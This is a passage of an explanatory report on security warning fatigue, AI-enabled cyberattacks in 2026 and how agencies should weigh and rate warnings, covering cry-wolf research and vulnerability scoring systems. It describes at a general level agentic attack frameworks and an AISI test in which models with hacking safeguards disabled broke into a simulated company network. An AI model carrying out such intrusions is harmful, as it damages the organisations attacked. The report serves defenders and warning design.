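# Security advisory fatigue and how to warn the public about AI cyber threats

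## What AI changes in cyberattacks and why people stop heeding warnings

Warning fatigue is a broad term for people responding less to warnings after receiving many of them. Computer security warnings come from government agencies, software makers, employers and the software itself, and much of the audience has ignored them since long before AI. This matters more now because during 2026 agencies began to warn that AI was helping attackers break into networks, and they mostly repeated advice that people had already heard and not followed.

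A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that gives outsiders access they should not have. An exploit is the code or technique an attacker uses to take advantage of that flaw, and a patch is an update that fixes the flaw. An advisory is a published notice that describes a security threat or flaw and what to do about it.

### AI-enabled attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, three staff members of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). They described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were running agentic offensive frameworks, which let AI models carry out many steps of a cyberattack with little human direction. Security testers wrote these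 programs for authorised mock attacks, but attackers now pair them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

The weaknesses were all familiar, and the AI agents had no tools that ordinary attackers lacked. But the frameworks work faster than a person, try everything, adjust immediately after a failure and cost little to run against many targets, so a misplaced access key that might have gone unnoticed for years can be found within minutes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes the incidents as automated attempts on one internet-facing service after another. Some caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold inside the network. The NCSC noted that the activity is noisy, so defenders who are watching can spot it easily, though future tools may be stealthier. It also said that ordinary good practice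 would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

AI also helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, pointed out that a model that helps developers find vulnerabilities in their software will also help attackers find them. When the British agency launched its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Yet at that date, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency did report more attacks, but through old weaknesses. So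 far there seem to be two separate trends, with many newly found flaws mostly showing up as patches, and attackers more quickly exploiting weaknesses that owners had left unfixed for years.

On 1 December the agency followed up with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), this time about what the newest models can do in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, had built a simulated company network without deliberately including a way in. KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack on this network in all twelve of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A slightly older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed the attack.

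The test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some share of British company networks, and it expected open models to reach comparable skill during 2027. It asked technical teams to take systems off the internet where they could and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)".

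### Three audiences

Households, organisations' leaders and technical staff encounter these attacks at different points, and households mostly encounter them as deceptive messages. In an earlier assessment of the threat to 2025, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and social engineering (tricking people into giving something away). Households can install updates and distrust unexpected requests, but they can do little else.

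Leaders control budgets and decide how long an old system stays in service. Horne criticised them most sharply, complaining of decades of "doing tech on the cheap" by running products past the end of their support and delaying upgrades to save money. Technical staff read the advisories and install the patches. The NCSC had already published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) for them, which concerns the many fixes that will be needed once AI has exposed decades of neglected flaws. Delay is also most dangerous on their systems, because the NCSC, in its assessment of the threat to 2027, expected AI tools to increase attacks on known vulnerabilities that had not yet been patched.

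### From warning to action

A warning can fail at several points between the sender and the action it asks for, and researchers have long tried to list them. In 2008 the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted an older model of how people process safety warnings to computer security, partly because designers kept asking users to do things they couldn't do. Disaster researchers have a similar list, in which people understand a warning, believe it and then "personalize" it, meaning they decide that it applies to them. Combining the two gives six steps. The failures in the right-hand column are invented examples of how an urgent patch notice might fail.

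| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | The message arrives | It goes to the mailbox of an administrator who has left |
| Noticed | The person attends to it long enough to take it in | It sits among forty emails that look the same |
| Understood | The person knows what it means and what to do | Nobody can tell whether the product name covers the box in the cupboard |
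| Believed | The person thinks the danger is real | The last three urgent notices came to nothing |
| Judged relevant | The person thinks it concerns them | A small firm assumes that attackers only want banks |
| Acted on | The person is willing and able to do it | No one may restart the server before the weekend |

Adherence is the share of people who follow a warning's instructions, so it counts only those who get through the last row. Cranor cautioned against reading such a list as a strict sequence, since people skip and repeat steps. The steps also take time. In *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), the National Academies reviewed research on public hazard alerts and described a period of "milling", in which people look for more information and confirm what they have heard before they protect themselves. Milling occurs regardless of the hazard or who sends the warning. Organisations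 probably do something similar when they check whether they run the affected product and find out who may approve the downtime, and a request to patch within hours leaves little time for this.

### Four causes of non-response

People who speak of fatigue usually run together four things that go wrong at different steps.

Habituation is an automatic loss of attention to a stimulus that keeps repeating, so people can fail to notice even a warning that is accurate, important and clear. Cranor added that frequent, intrusive warnings about minor hazards may lead people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. This is called generalisation of habituation, and it means that one sender's warnings can make people ignore another's. The remedy is to send warnings less often and make them less alike, because a better explanation does not help readers who never reach it.

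The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in warnings, or of response to them, after earlier warnings were not followed by harm. People notice and understand the warning but do not believe it. Cranor placed the problem among attitudes and beliefs, noting that a user who has seen an indicator give false positives may take it less seriously next time. A sender with this problem needs to issue fewer false alarms or explain better why the last one was reasonable. A brighter banner would draw more attention to the warning but would not restore trust.

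Some people fail at the final step because they lack the capacity to act. Cranor gave the case of a user who knows the anti-virus software is out of date and wants to update it but cannot find the menu item. A technical team has the same problem on a larger scale when it believes every advisory it reads but lacks the time to install all the patches. Another urgent advisory adds to that team's queue. The team needs more staff, automation, or a ranking of which patches can wait.

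The remaining cause is that people weigh the advice and conclude that following it is more trouble than it is worth. This is the most uncomfortable cause for those who issue warnings, because their audience may be right.

### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users reject security advice because following it takes more effort than it is worth. The usual view was that they were lazy or ignorant. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Herley's main examples were password rules, advice on spotting fraudulent web addresses, and browser warnings about website certificates.

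He gave the example of an attack that hits 1% of users in a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is a tenth of an hour a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. For phishing, in which a fake message or site tricks people into handing over passwords, he divided an estimated $60 million in annual US losses by 180 million online adults. The result was 33 cents each, or less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage of the time. Asking the same people to spend one minute a day studying web addresses would have cost about $15.9 billion a year in time, valued at twice the minimum wage.

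Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than Δp × H, where H is the harm to a victim and Δp is how much the advice lowers the chance of becoming one. Herley thought security experts went wrong by talking only about H, the worst case, when most users came to no harm. He put the yearly chance of falling for phishing at 0.37%, which makes the harm to a victim about 270 times the average harm per user. The gap was even wider for certificate warnings. Fraudulent sites at the time hardly ever used certificates, so the warnings appeared almost entirely on legitimate sites with clerical errors, and Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

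That example also shows how Herley's argument differs from the similar cry-wolf effect. People affected by false alarms stop believing the warning, whereas Herley's user may believe it completely and still not follow it because the expected loss is small.

The argument has limits, some of which Herley stated himself. He thought most of the advice did some good. His figures are from 2009 and depend on American banks refunding nearly all fraud losses, so that a phished customer lost time but little money. The calculation is different for households whose losses nobody refunds. He also used averages, and a person whom attackers single out has far more to gain from the same precautions. He praised a scheme that showed anti-phishing lessons only to people who had just clicked on a fraudulent link, because it took no time or effort from anyone else.

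The arithmetic shows that ignoring the advice was sensible, but it does not show that users ignored it for that reason. Someone who clicks a warning away out of habit behaves the same way.

AI changes the inputs to Herley's calculation. If cheaper attacks tripled the risk in his first example from 1% to 3%, the break-even point would rise from one second a day to three. Asking every household to do a daily chore would still not be worthwhile, but an update that installs itself would be. For organisations H is much larger, and no bank refunds a company that has lost its network. Many leaders have nonetheless made a similar calculation and kept an old system because replacing it cost more than the risk seemed to warrant. In December the NCSC said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. A useful warning would give those leaders a new figure for their calculation,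 such as the $168 median in AISI's test. Another option is to change who pays for breaches, and the British government has announced plans to consult on making technology companies liable for those caused by their insecure products.

### What people say about security fatigue

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the study that popularized the term "security fatigue", which it defined as a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. Its researchers had interviewed 40 computer users about topics such as online shopping, online banking and security icons. *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016) reports that the interviews took place between January and March 2011, with people from the Washington area and central Pennsylvania. None of the questions was about fatigue, but more than half of the participants brought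 it up.

*‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, a NIST release, quotes one computer user as saying of security warnings, "I don't pay any attention to those things anymore." Others were tired of passwords and of locking themselves out of their accounts. Many did not think they were important enough to attack. *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users*, in Dark Reading, quotes one as saying, "If they want to steal my blueberry muffin recipe, they can go ahead." Some thought security was the job of their bank or of someone with more experience, and some asked how they could protect their data when large organisations could not.

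These remarks are good evidence that people feel worn down, though a sample of 40 people from two regions cannot show how common the feeling is. They are poor evidence of why people fail to respond. The muffin remark sounds like the reasoned judgment Herley describes, or like a warning that failed at the relevance step. The complaints about passwords suggest a lack of capacity. The participant who no longer pays attention might have habituated, lost trust after false alarms, or decided that it is not worth the effort, and might not know which. Habituation is especially hard to detect in interviews because it is automatic, and people cannot report a message they did not notice.

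NIST recommended limiting the number of security decisions users have to make, making the right action simple, and designing for consistency. The first two would help with users' limited capacity and reduce the effort that Herley weighs against the benefits of following advice. Consistency is harder to judge. It spares people from relearning the same decision, but habituation spreads most easily between warnings that look alike, so using consistent warnings for the wrong audience may lose readers who were still paying attention.

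## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a warning

Herley judged security advice by comparing the effort of following it with the harm it prevents. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning can make the same comparison, which meteorologists have studied since the 1950s as the cost-loss problem. Solving the problem gives the lowest probability of harm at which a precaution is worth taking.

### The cost-loss rule

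Suppose a precaution costs C, the harm it prevents would cost L, and without it the harm happens with probability p. People who take the precaution pay C whatever happens. People who don't take it pay L with probability p and otherwise nothing, which averages p × L over many such decisions. The precaution is cheaper on average when C < p × L, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

p > C / L

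Suppose a company is deciding whether to install an emergency patch that would cost £20,000 in downtime, testing and overtime. A breach would cost £2 million, so C/L is 0.01 and the patch is worth installing once the chance of a breach passes 1%. At exactly 1%, patching after each of 100 such warnings costs £2 million, the same as the one breach the company could expect if it ignored them all. At 2%, patching every time still costs £2 million but prevents two expected breaches, or £4 million of damage, even though the other 98 warnings come to nothing.

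A false alarm is a warning that no event follows, and a miss is an event that no warning preceded. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. If a breach costs 100 times as much as the patch, every warning could have been right to issue even with a false alarm ratio of 98%. A manager's complaint that "they told us to patch and nothing happened" therefore doesn't show that the warning was a mistake.

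The example assumes that the patch removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, the threshold doubles to 2%, because, as Herley argues, only the reduction in risk counts. The example also counts only the money lost, but a firm that would go bankrupt from a £2 million loss should act when the chance of a breach is well below 1%. Most companies would have installed the patch at the next scheduled update anyway, so for them C is only the extra cost of installing it now, and p is only the chance of a breach in the weeks before that update.

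The sender's costs also differ from the recipients'. Publishing an advisory costs an agency almost nothing, and people blame it more for a miss than for a false alarm. LeClerc (2014) notes in the doctoral psychology dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that weather forecasters tend to "overforecast" for this reason. Costs also vary among recipients. A small shop that would lose £2,000 in sales by patching on a working day, and £50,000 in a breach, has a threshold of 4%. An urgent notice about a flaw with a 2% chance of leading to a breach is therefore good advice for the company above but bad advice for the shop.

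### When a lower threshold stops paying

So far, the only cost of each false alarm has been C. If a false alarm also makes people less likely to follow the next warning (the cry-wolf effect), the sender has to count that loss too.

In this invented example, a patch again costs £20,000 and a breach £2 million. In one year a company faces two flaws that each carry a 10% chance of a breach if unpatched, and eight that each carry a 2% chance. Patching a 10% flaw saves £200,000 on average, a gain of £180,000 after paying for the patch. Patching a 2% flaw saves £40,000 on average, a gain of £20,000. An agency can warn about only the two serious flaws or about all ten. Suppose 60% of companies follow its warnings when it sends only two.

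| What the agency warns about | Share of companies that respond | Average gain per company |
|---|---|---|
| The two serious flaws | 60% | £216,000 |
| All ten, with no loss of response | 60% | £312,000 |
| All ten, with some loss | 50% | £260,000 |
| All ten, with a larger loss | 40% | £208,000 |

The eight extra warnings are worth sending unless they push the response from 60% to below about 42%, a loss of nearly a third of the agency's audience. The response can fall that far because each flaw carries a 2% chance, which is double the threshold. If the chance were 1.1%, patching each flaw would gain only £2,000, and a fall in response from 60% to 57% would make the extra warnings harmful.

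At exactly 1%, an extra warning gains nothing, so it does net harm if it makes people respond less to later ones. The best threshold is therefore somewhat higher than C/L if false alarms reduce later response, and how much higher depends on how much they reduce it. LeClerc credits the meteorological version of this argument to Roulston and Smith, who proposed in 2004 that forecasters raise their thresholds and accept more misses, because people would trust and follow the remaining warnings more.

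### Laboratory evidence

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested the proposal in an experiment, published as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) and described in full in LeClerc's dissertation. They already had reason to suspect that false alarms were a problem. In an earlier version of the task, a computer aid told students when to act, and nearly 60% of its recommendations to act were false alarms. On average, the students stopped following it after three rounds.

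In the new experiment, 388 psychology students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights they saw a temperature forecast, based on real forecasts for two cities in Washington State, and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Most students also got advice from the computer aid. The researchers set the aid to recommend salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of a freeze, depending on the group, which changed how often it gave false alarms. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of a freeze. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

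The researchers dropped 34 students who had not taken the task seriously or had salted every night. For the rest, they measured trust on a scale from 1 to 6. They also calculated a compliance score by comparing the advised students' decisions with the control group's. A score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference.

| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | Freezes missed, of 18 | Compliance score | Trust |
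|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

Students whose aid recommended salt at 10% followed it significantly less than those whose aid used the correct threshold of 20%, and made worse decisions. Only nine extra false alarms produced this cry-wolf effect. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold to 30% did not significantly improve decisions, trust or compliance compared with 20%. At 40%, the aid missed most of the freezes and had no influence on what students did, although they rated it the most trustworthy of the four.

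Other researchers have cited the experiment both for and against a cry-wolf effect, and both readings have some basis. Cutting needless warnings down to the correct threshold improved compliance, but cutting useful ones did not. LeClerc and Joslyn themselves judged that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

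Giving the probability helped more than changing the threshold. With the aid set at 20%, students who also saw the chance of a freeze had a compliance score of 1.20, against 1.11 for those who got only the advice, and their decisions were clearly better. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports a similar result from a game in which 240 students could pay tokens in each of 100 rounds to avoid a possible loss of 100. When protection was expensive, at 75 tokens, most players risked the loss by default. In the rounds where they should have paid, 22% did so with no forecast, 62% with only a recommendation and 88% when they saw the probability.

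In Bolton and Katok's laboratory experiment, players were less likely to follow a forecast that called for a change from their usual choice if past forecasts had been wrong. The effect was larger when the forecast gave only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok attributed this to players losing faith in the forecast and going back to what they would have done without one. If this holds outside the laboratory, false alarms should do the most damage where the default is to wait, as with an administrator who patches once a month, and very little where updates install automatically.

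Giving people a probability can discourage them from acting when the number is low. In LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, where salting was worthwhile if the chance of a freeze was above 17%, students who saw a probability of 17% to 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They seem to have taken the low number as a reason to do nothing. Serious breaches are usually less likely than that for any one company, so a probability that makes a warning more credible might also make companies less likely to act on it.

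### Tornado warnings

Players in laboratory games lose tokens or play money, so tornado warnings are a better guide to what happens when people's safety is at stake. About three in four of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with high and low false alarm ratios, holding other influences constant. They found that a tornado could be expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people, and injure between 14% and 32% more, in an area whose ratio was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas differ). This is the best evidence that false alarms increase deaths. They also found that longer notice of a tornado saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, and concluded that the Weather Service could not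 reduce casualties by trading longer notice for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

The Weather Service made a similar trade anyway. After 2011 it worked to cut false alarms, and the average notice given by tornado warnings fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

Deaths are an indirect measure, because they don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, asking them within a month of a severe storm what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But the county's actual ratio did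 not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Many had a different idea of what a false alarm was, and the Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning has proved false.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to a different conclusion. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States online in 2016 and compared the answers with each county's warning record over the previous five years. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who perceived a higher false alarm ratio were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 1% higher for each percentage point. Of the respondents, 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, though 44% said they would be more critical of them. Lim and colleagues advised forecasters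 to issue a warning when undecided.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people soon after a particular storm, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered, or were willing to say, about a past one. The samples also came from different regions and periods. The earlier survey left out mobile homes and took place before most people received alerts on their phones.

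The most important difference may be statistical. False alarms were so common in the southeastern counties, averaging 87% to 88% of warnings, that the counties differed little from one another. About 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. An average county had also had only about 12 or 13 warnings, so its ratio depended heavily on luck. Both problems make a real effect harder to detect. The link between perceived false alarms and action could also run the other way, since people who pay attention to warnings and take shelter are most likely to notice when nothing comes.

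Trainor and colleagues' result is also open to doubt, because it is hard to see how a county's false alarm ratio could make residents distrust warnings if they don't know what the ratio is. It may affect them without their being able to report it, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that the survey did not measure. Together, the studies make a modest effect likely, but they don't support the belief that a few false alarms will make the public stop listening.

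### How much to raise the threshold

Nobody has measured this effect as directly for cyber advisories, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. In the salting experiment, the compliance score fell by about a tenth, from 1.16 to 1.05, when the aid gave too many warnings. If the agency in the earlier example lost a tenth of its response by sending eight extra warnings, those warnings would be worth sending as long as each flaw carried more than a 1.25% chance of a breach, instead of 1%. If it lost a quarter of its response, the threshold would be 1.75%.

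These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about p, because an estimate of p for a new kind of attack can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In a borderline case, an agency will usually gain more from finding out how likely the attack is than from worrying about false alarms. However, the calculation covers only ten warnings a year and leaves out the harm that one agency's false alarms may do to how people respond to other agencies' warnings.

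Cyber warnings also differ from weather warnings in how easily people can check them, which could make the effect of false alarms smaller or larger. Sheltering does not stop a tornado, so everyone can see afterwards whether the warning was right. But a company that patches and has no breach cannot tell whether the patch stopped an attack or the warning was unnecessary. This makes false alarms less obvious, but it also hides the successes that would build trust.

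### Estimating the chance of an AI-enabled attack

The probability in the rule, p, is the chance that somebody will attack a given organisation in the way the warning describes, multiplied by the chance that the attempt will succeed. If one attempt in five succeeds, the company with the 1% threshold should act once it has a 5% chance of facing an attempt. Evidence about AI threats often bears on only one of these two chances, and sometimes on neither.

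**Capability shown in a test.** The AISI test that prompted the NCSC's post of 1 December used a simulated network called Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with a security company, SpecterOps, and gave it separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software to detect malicious activity. The models began connected to the network but without a login, and had to take control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run that finished, in a median of 42.6 hours and at a cost of $429.

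According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The two Astra models got into Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. This is strong evidence that the best models can get through a network with decent defences without human help.

The test is weaker evidence about how often such attacks would succeed against a real company. The simulated network was easier to attack because it had no defenders, one important Windows protection was turned off, and its patches dated from before September 2026. But real networks have careless users and forgotten old systems, and a human attacker could steer the model or give it a bigger budget. KBY Technologies reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The test also provides almost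 no evidence of how many people are attempting such attacks, though few would be put off by a price of $168 per attempt.

A test like this can support a warning to prepare, but on its own it is a poor reason for an emergency notice. It does give organisations good reason to redo an old risk assessment, replace unsupported systems and take services off the internet, all of which take months and are worth doing even if the attacks come later than expected. The test also can't show whether patching within hours, which the NCSC also asked for, would have kept the models out of the network, because its patches were out of date.

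The events of 2026 show how long attacks can lag behind capability. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026). By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later the NCSC reported the rise that had begun that month. The June warning would have looked like a false alarm in September, but by December it would probably have looked early. A capability warning should therefore include a date by which the sender expects to see attacks, so that people can score it later.

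Only observed attacks can show that someone is trying to attack with AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) also reports that CISA, the US cyber agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. An earlier FBI advisory described one such tool, which attackers had used since at least August against targets in finance, healthcare, energy and other industries.

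This kind of evidence can support an urgent and specific warning because investigators can say which systems the attackers targeted and how they got in. The NCSC's November account of attackers trying exposed services and misplaced access keys gave these details, and it supports urgent patching and clean-up better than the December test does.

It is hard to estimate the probability of an attack from a list of incidents. A company needs to know roughly how many organisations like it were attacked, and out of how many, but a word like "numerous" gives no total. The FBI did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted. A list of incidents also does not show whether AI added to the number of attacks or just replaced the tools the same criminals would have used. If AI only replaced those tools, the chance of an attempted attack has not changed much, though a faster attacker leaves less time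 to respond.

In October 2026 somebody attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. Sean Lawson wrote that month in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* that some people had linked the attack to AI agents without evidence. The attack was real, so operators of similar systems had reason to check theirs. The claim about AI was separate and had larger consequences, because if AI agents could do this easily, every operator would be more likely to be attacked. A sender could warn about the attack immediately and not mention AI until investigators found some sign that it was involved.

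It was not even clear at first that the outages in the United States that autumn were attacks. They affected Microsoft platforms and systems at the Department of Agriculture and the National Security Agency while officials were warning about AI. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture did report a cybersecurity incident. An agency that blamed AI-enabled attackers for all the outages would have been wrong about most of them. The one incident was worth investigating, but it did not make the other outages more suspicious.

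Suspicion can still justify a request if complying costs little enough. Asking an engineer to spend two hours looking through logs might cost £200. If an intrusion could cause a £2 million loss, the check is worth doing when the probability of that loss is at least one in 10,000, provided the check would catch the intrusion in time. An agency that has only a suspicion can ask organisations to look for particular signs and report what they find, while telling them that it does not yet know the cause. The reports may then give it evidence that a stronger warning is justified, or that no warning is needed.

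## Rating severity and likelihood

People who receive a warning need to know how serious the threat is and how likely it is to reach them, because they usually have other things to do. Security teams make this judgement every day about software flaws. About 212 new CVEs, which are flaws with their own identifiers in a public catalogue, appeared each day in early 2026 (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026, *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*). No organisation can fix them all at once, so teams rank them, mostly with four public systems. These systems measure different things, and people often mistakenly use one as if it measured another. Anyone who grades a public warning can make the same mistake.

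### How the four systems work

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. The software's maker or an analyst at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) usually scores the flaw by answering eight questions. Four concern how hard an attack is: whether the attacker can reach the software over a network, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what kind of account the attacker needs, and whether a user has to help, for example by clicking a link. Three concern how far the attacker could read data, alter it or stop the system working. The remaining question, called scope, is whether the attacker could get beyond the flawed software into other parts of the system.

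Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas for version 3, the most widely used. If the attacker cannot get beyond the flawed software, they are:

Ease of attack = 8.22 × network access × complexity × account needed × user's help

Damage = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Score = ease of attack + damage

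C, I and A are the weights for loss of confidentiality (reading data), integrity (altering it) and availability (stopping the system). Scorers add the ease-of-attack and damage scores. If the attack can reach beyond the vulnerable component, they use a slightly different damage formula and multiply the sum by 1.08. They cap the result at 10 and round it up to one decimal place. Scores of 9.0 and above are labeled Critical, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are labeled High. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker easily take full control of a system over the internet, without an account or anyone's help, gets 3.9 for ease of attack and 5.9 for damage, for a total of 9.8.

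None of the eight questions is about whether anybody is using the flaw. Organisations can adjust a score for published attack code or for the importance of their own system, but the NVD does not supply these adjustments by default (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*).

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams that also maintains CVSS, publishes new scores every day. A machine-learning model calculates them from inputs that include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS answers, mentions online and published attack code. The model learns from security companies' records of real attacks. Their sensors detect attacks over a network more easily than attacks that need physical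 access, so EPSS may underrate the latter. The probability also covers attacks anywhere in the world, whereas the cost-loss rule needs the chance of a breach at one company. A company that keeps the affected software off the internet may face a much smaller risk.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order to federal agencies that created the catalog, requires reliable evidence of exploitation before a flaw is added. Each entry names the product, the action required and a due date for federal agencies, but the catalog does not rank entries. In February 2026 it had 1,513 entries, or about one in 220 of all CVEs. CISA's staff add entries by hand, mostly on working days, and can add only flaws they know about. VulnCheck, a private company, keeps a longer list that includes CISA's and had 4,599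 entries at that time.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. In CISA's (2022) version, an analyst answers three questions about the flaw: whether attackers are using it or a public method of attack exists, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the software. The analyst then judges how much the affected organisations' essential work and the public's well-being depend on the software. The result is one of four labels. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal update schedule, and Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means involving the leadership as well and fixing it as soon as possible.

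| System | Based on | Result | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Technical features of the flaw | Score from 0 to 10 | How much damage could it do? |
| EPSS | Features of the flaw and past attacks | Probability for the next 30 days | Is anyone likely to exploit it soon? |
| KEV | Reports of attacks | Listed or not | Has anyone exploited it already? |
| SSVC | Attacks, automation, control and the organisation's work | One of four actions | What should we do about it? |

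In June 2026 CISA stopped requiring federal agencies to rank flaws by CVSS. Agencies now set priorities by whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate every step of an attack, and whether attackers would gain partial or total control (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Three of these factors correspond to questions in SSVC.

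### One flaw through all four systems

On 19 December 2025 the NVD published CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in n8n, a program that companies use to automate routine office work. Anyone with an ordinary account on an n8n server could use the flaw to run their own code there. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructs the flaw's scores as they stood at the time.

The flaw's first CVSS score was 9.9. A week after publication, its EPSS score was 0.035, an estimated 3.5% chance of exploitation within 30 days. By the thirtieth day, the NVD had added its own CVSS score of 8.8 and the EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 11 March 2026, 82 days after publication.

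The CVSS score for the n8n flaw fell by more than a point although the software had not changed. With every other answer the same, the formulas give 9.9 if an attacker could get from n8n into other systems and 8.8 if not. Scorers often disagree about this question, which CVSS calls scope. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which people rated the same flaw differently from one another and from their own earlier ratings, largely because definitions such as that of scope were ambiguous.

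For SSVC, the attacker needs an account, which by CISA's guide usually means that the attack cannot run fully automatically, and running code on the server amounts to total control of the program. With those two answers, the tree gives these results:

| State of exploitation | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks or public method | Track | Track | Track* |
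| Public method of attack | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Attackers are using it | Track | Attend | Act |

So even after the KEV listing, no single grade would have suited every organisation, because one could reasonably wait until its next scheduled update to fix the flaw while another called in its leadership.

A team that ranked new flaws by CVSS would have moved this one down in January, just as exploitation became likely. The case illustrates the weakness of severity scores well, but Martinuz and Ceravolo chose it as an illustration, so larger samples are needed to tell whether EPSS usually does better.

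### Coverage and efficiency

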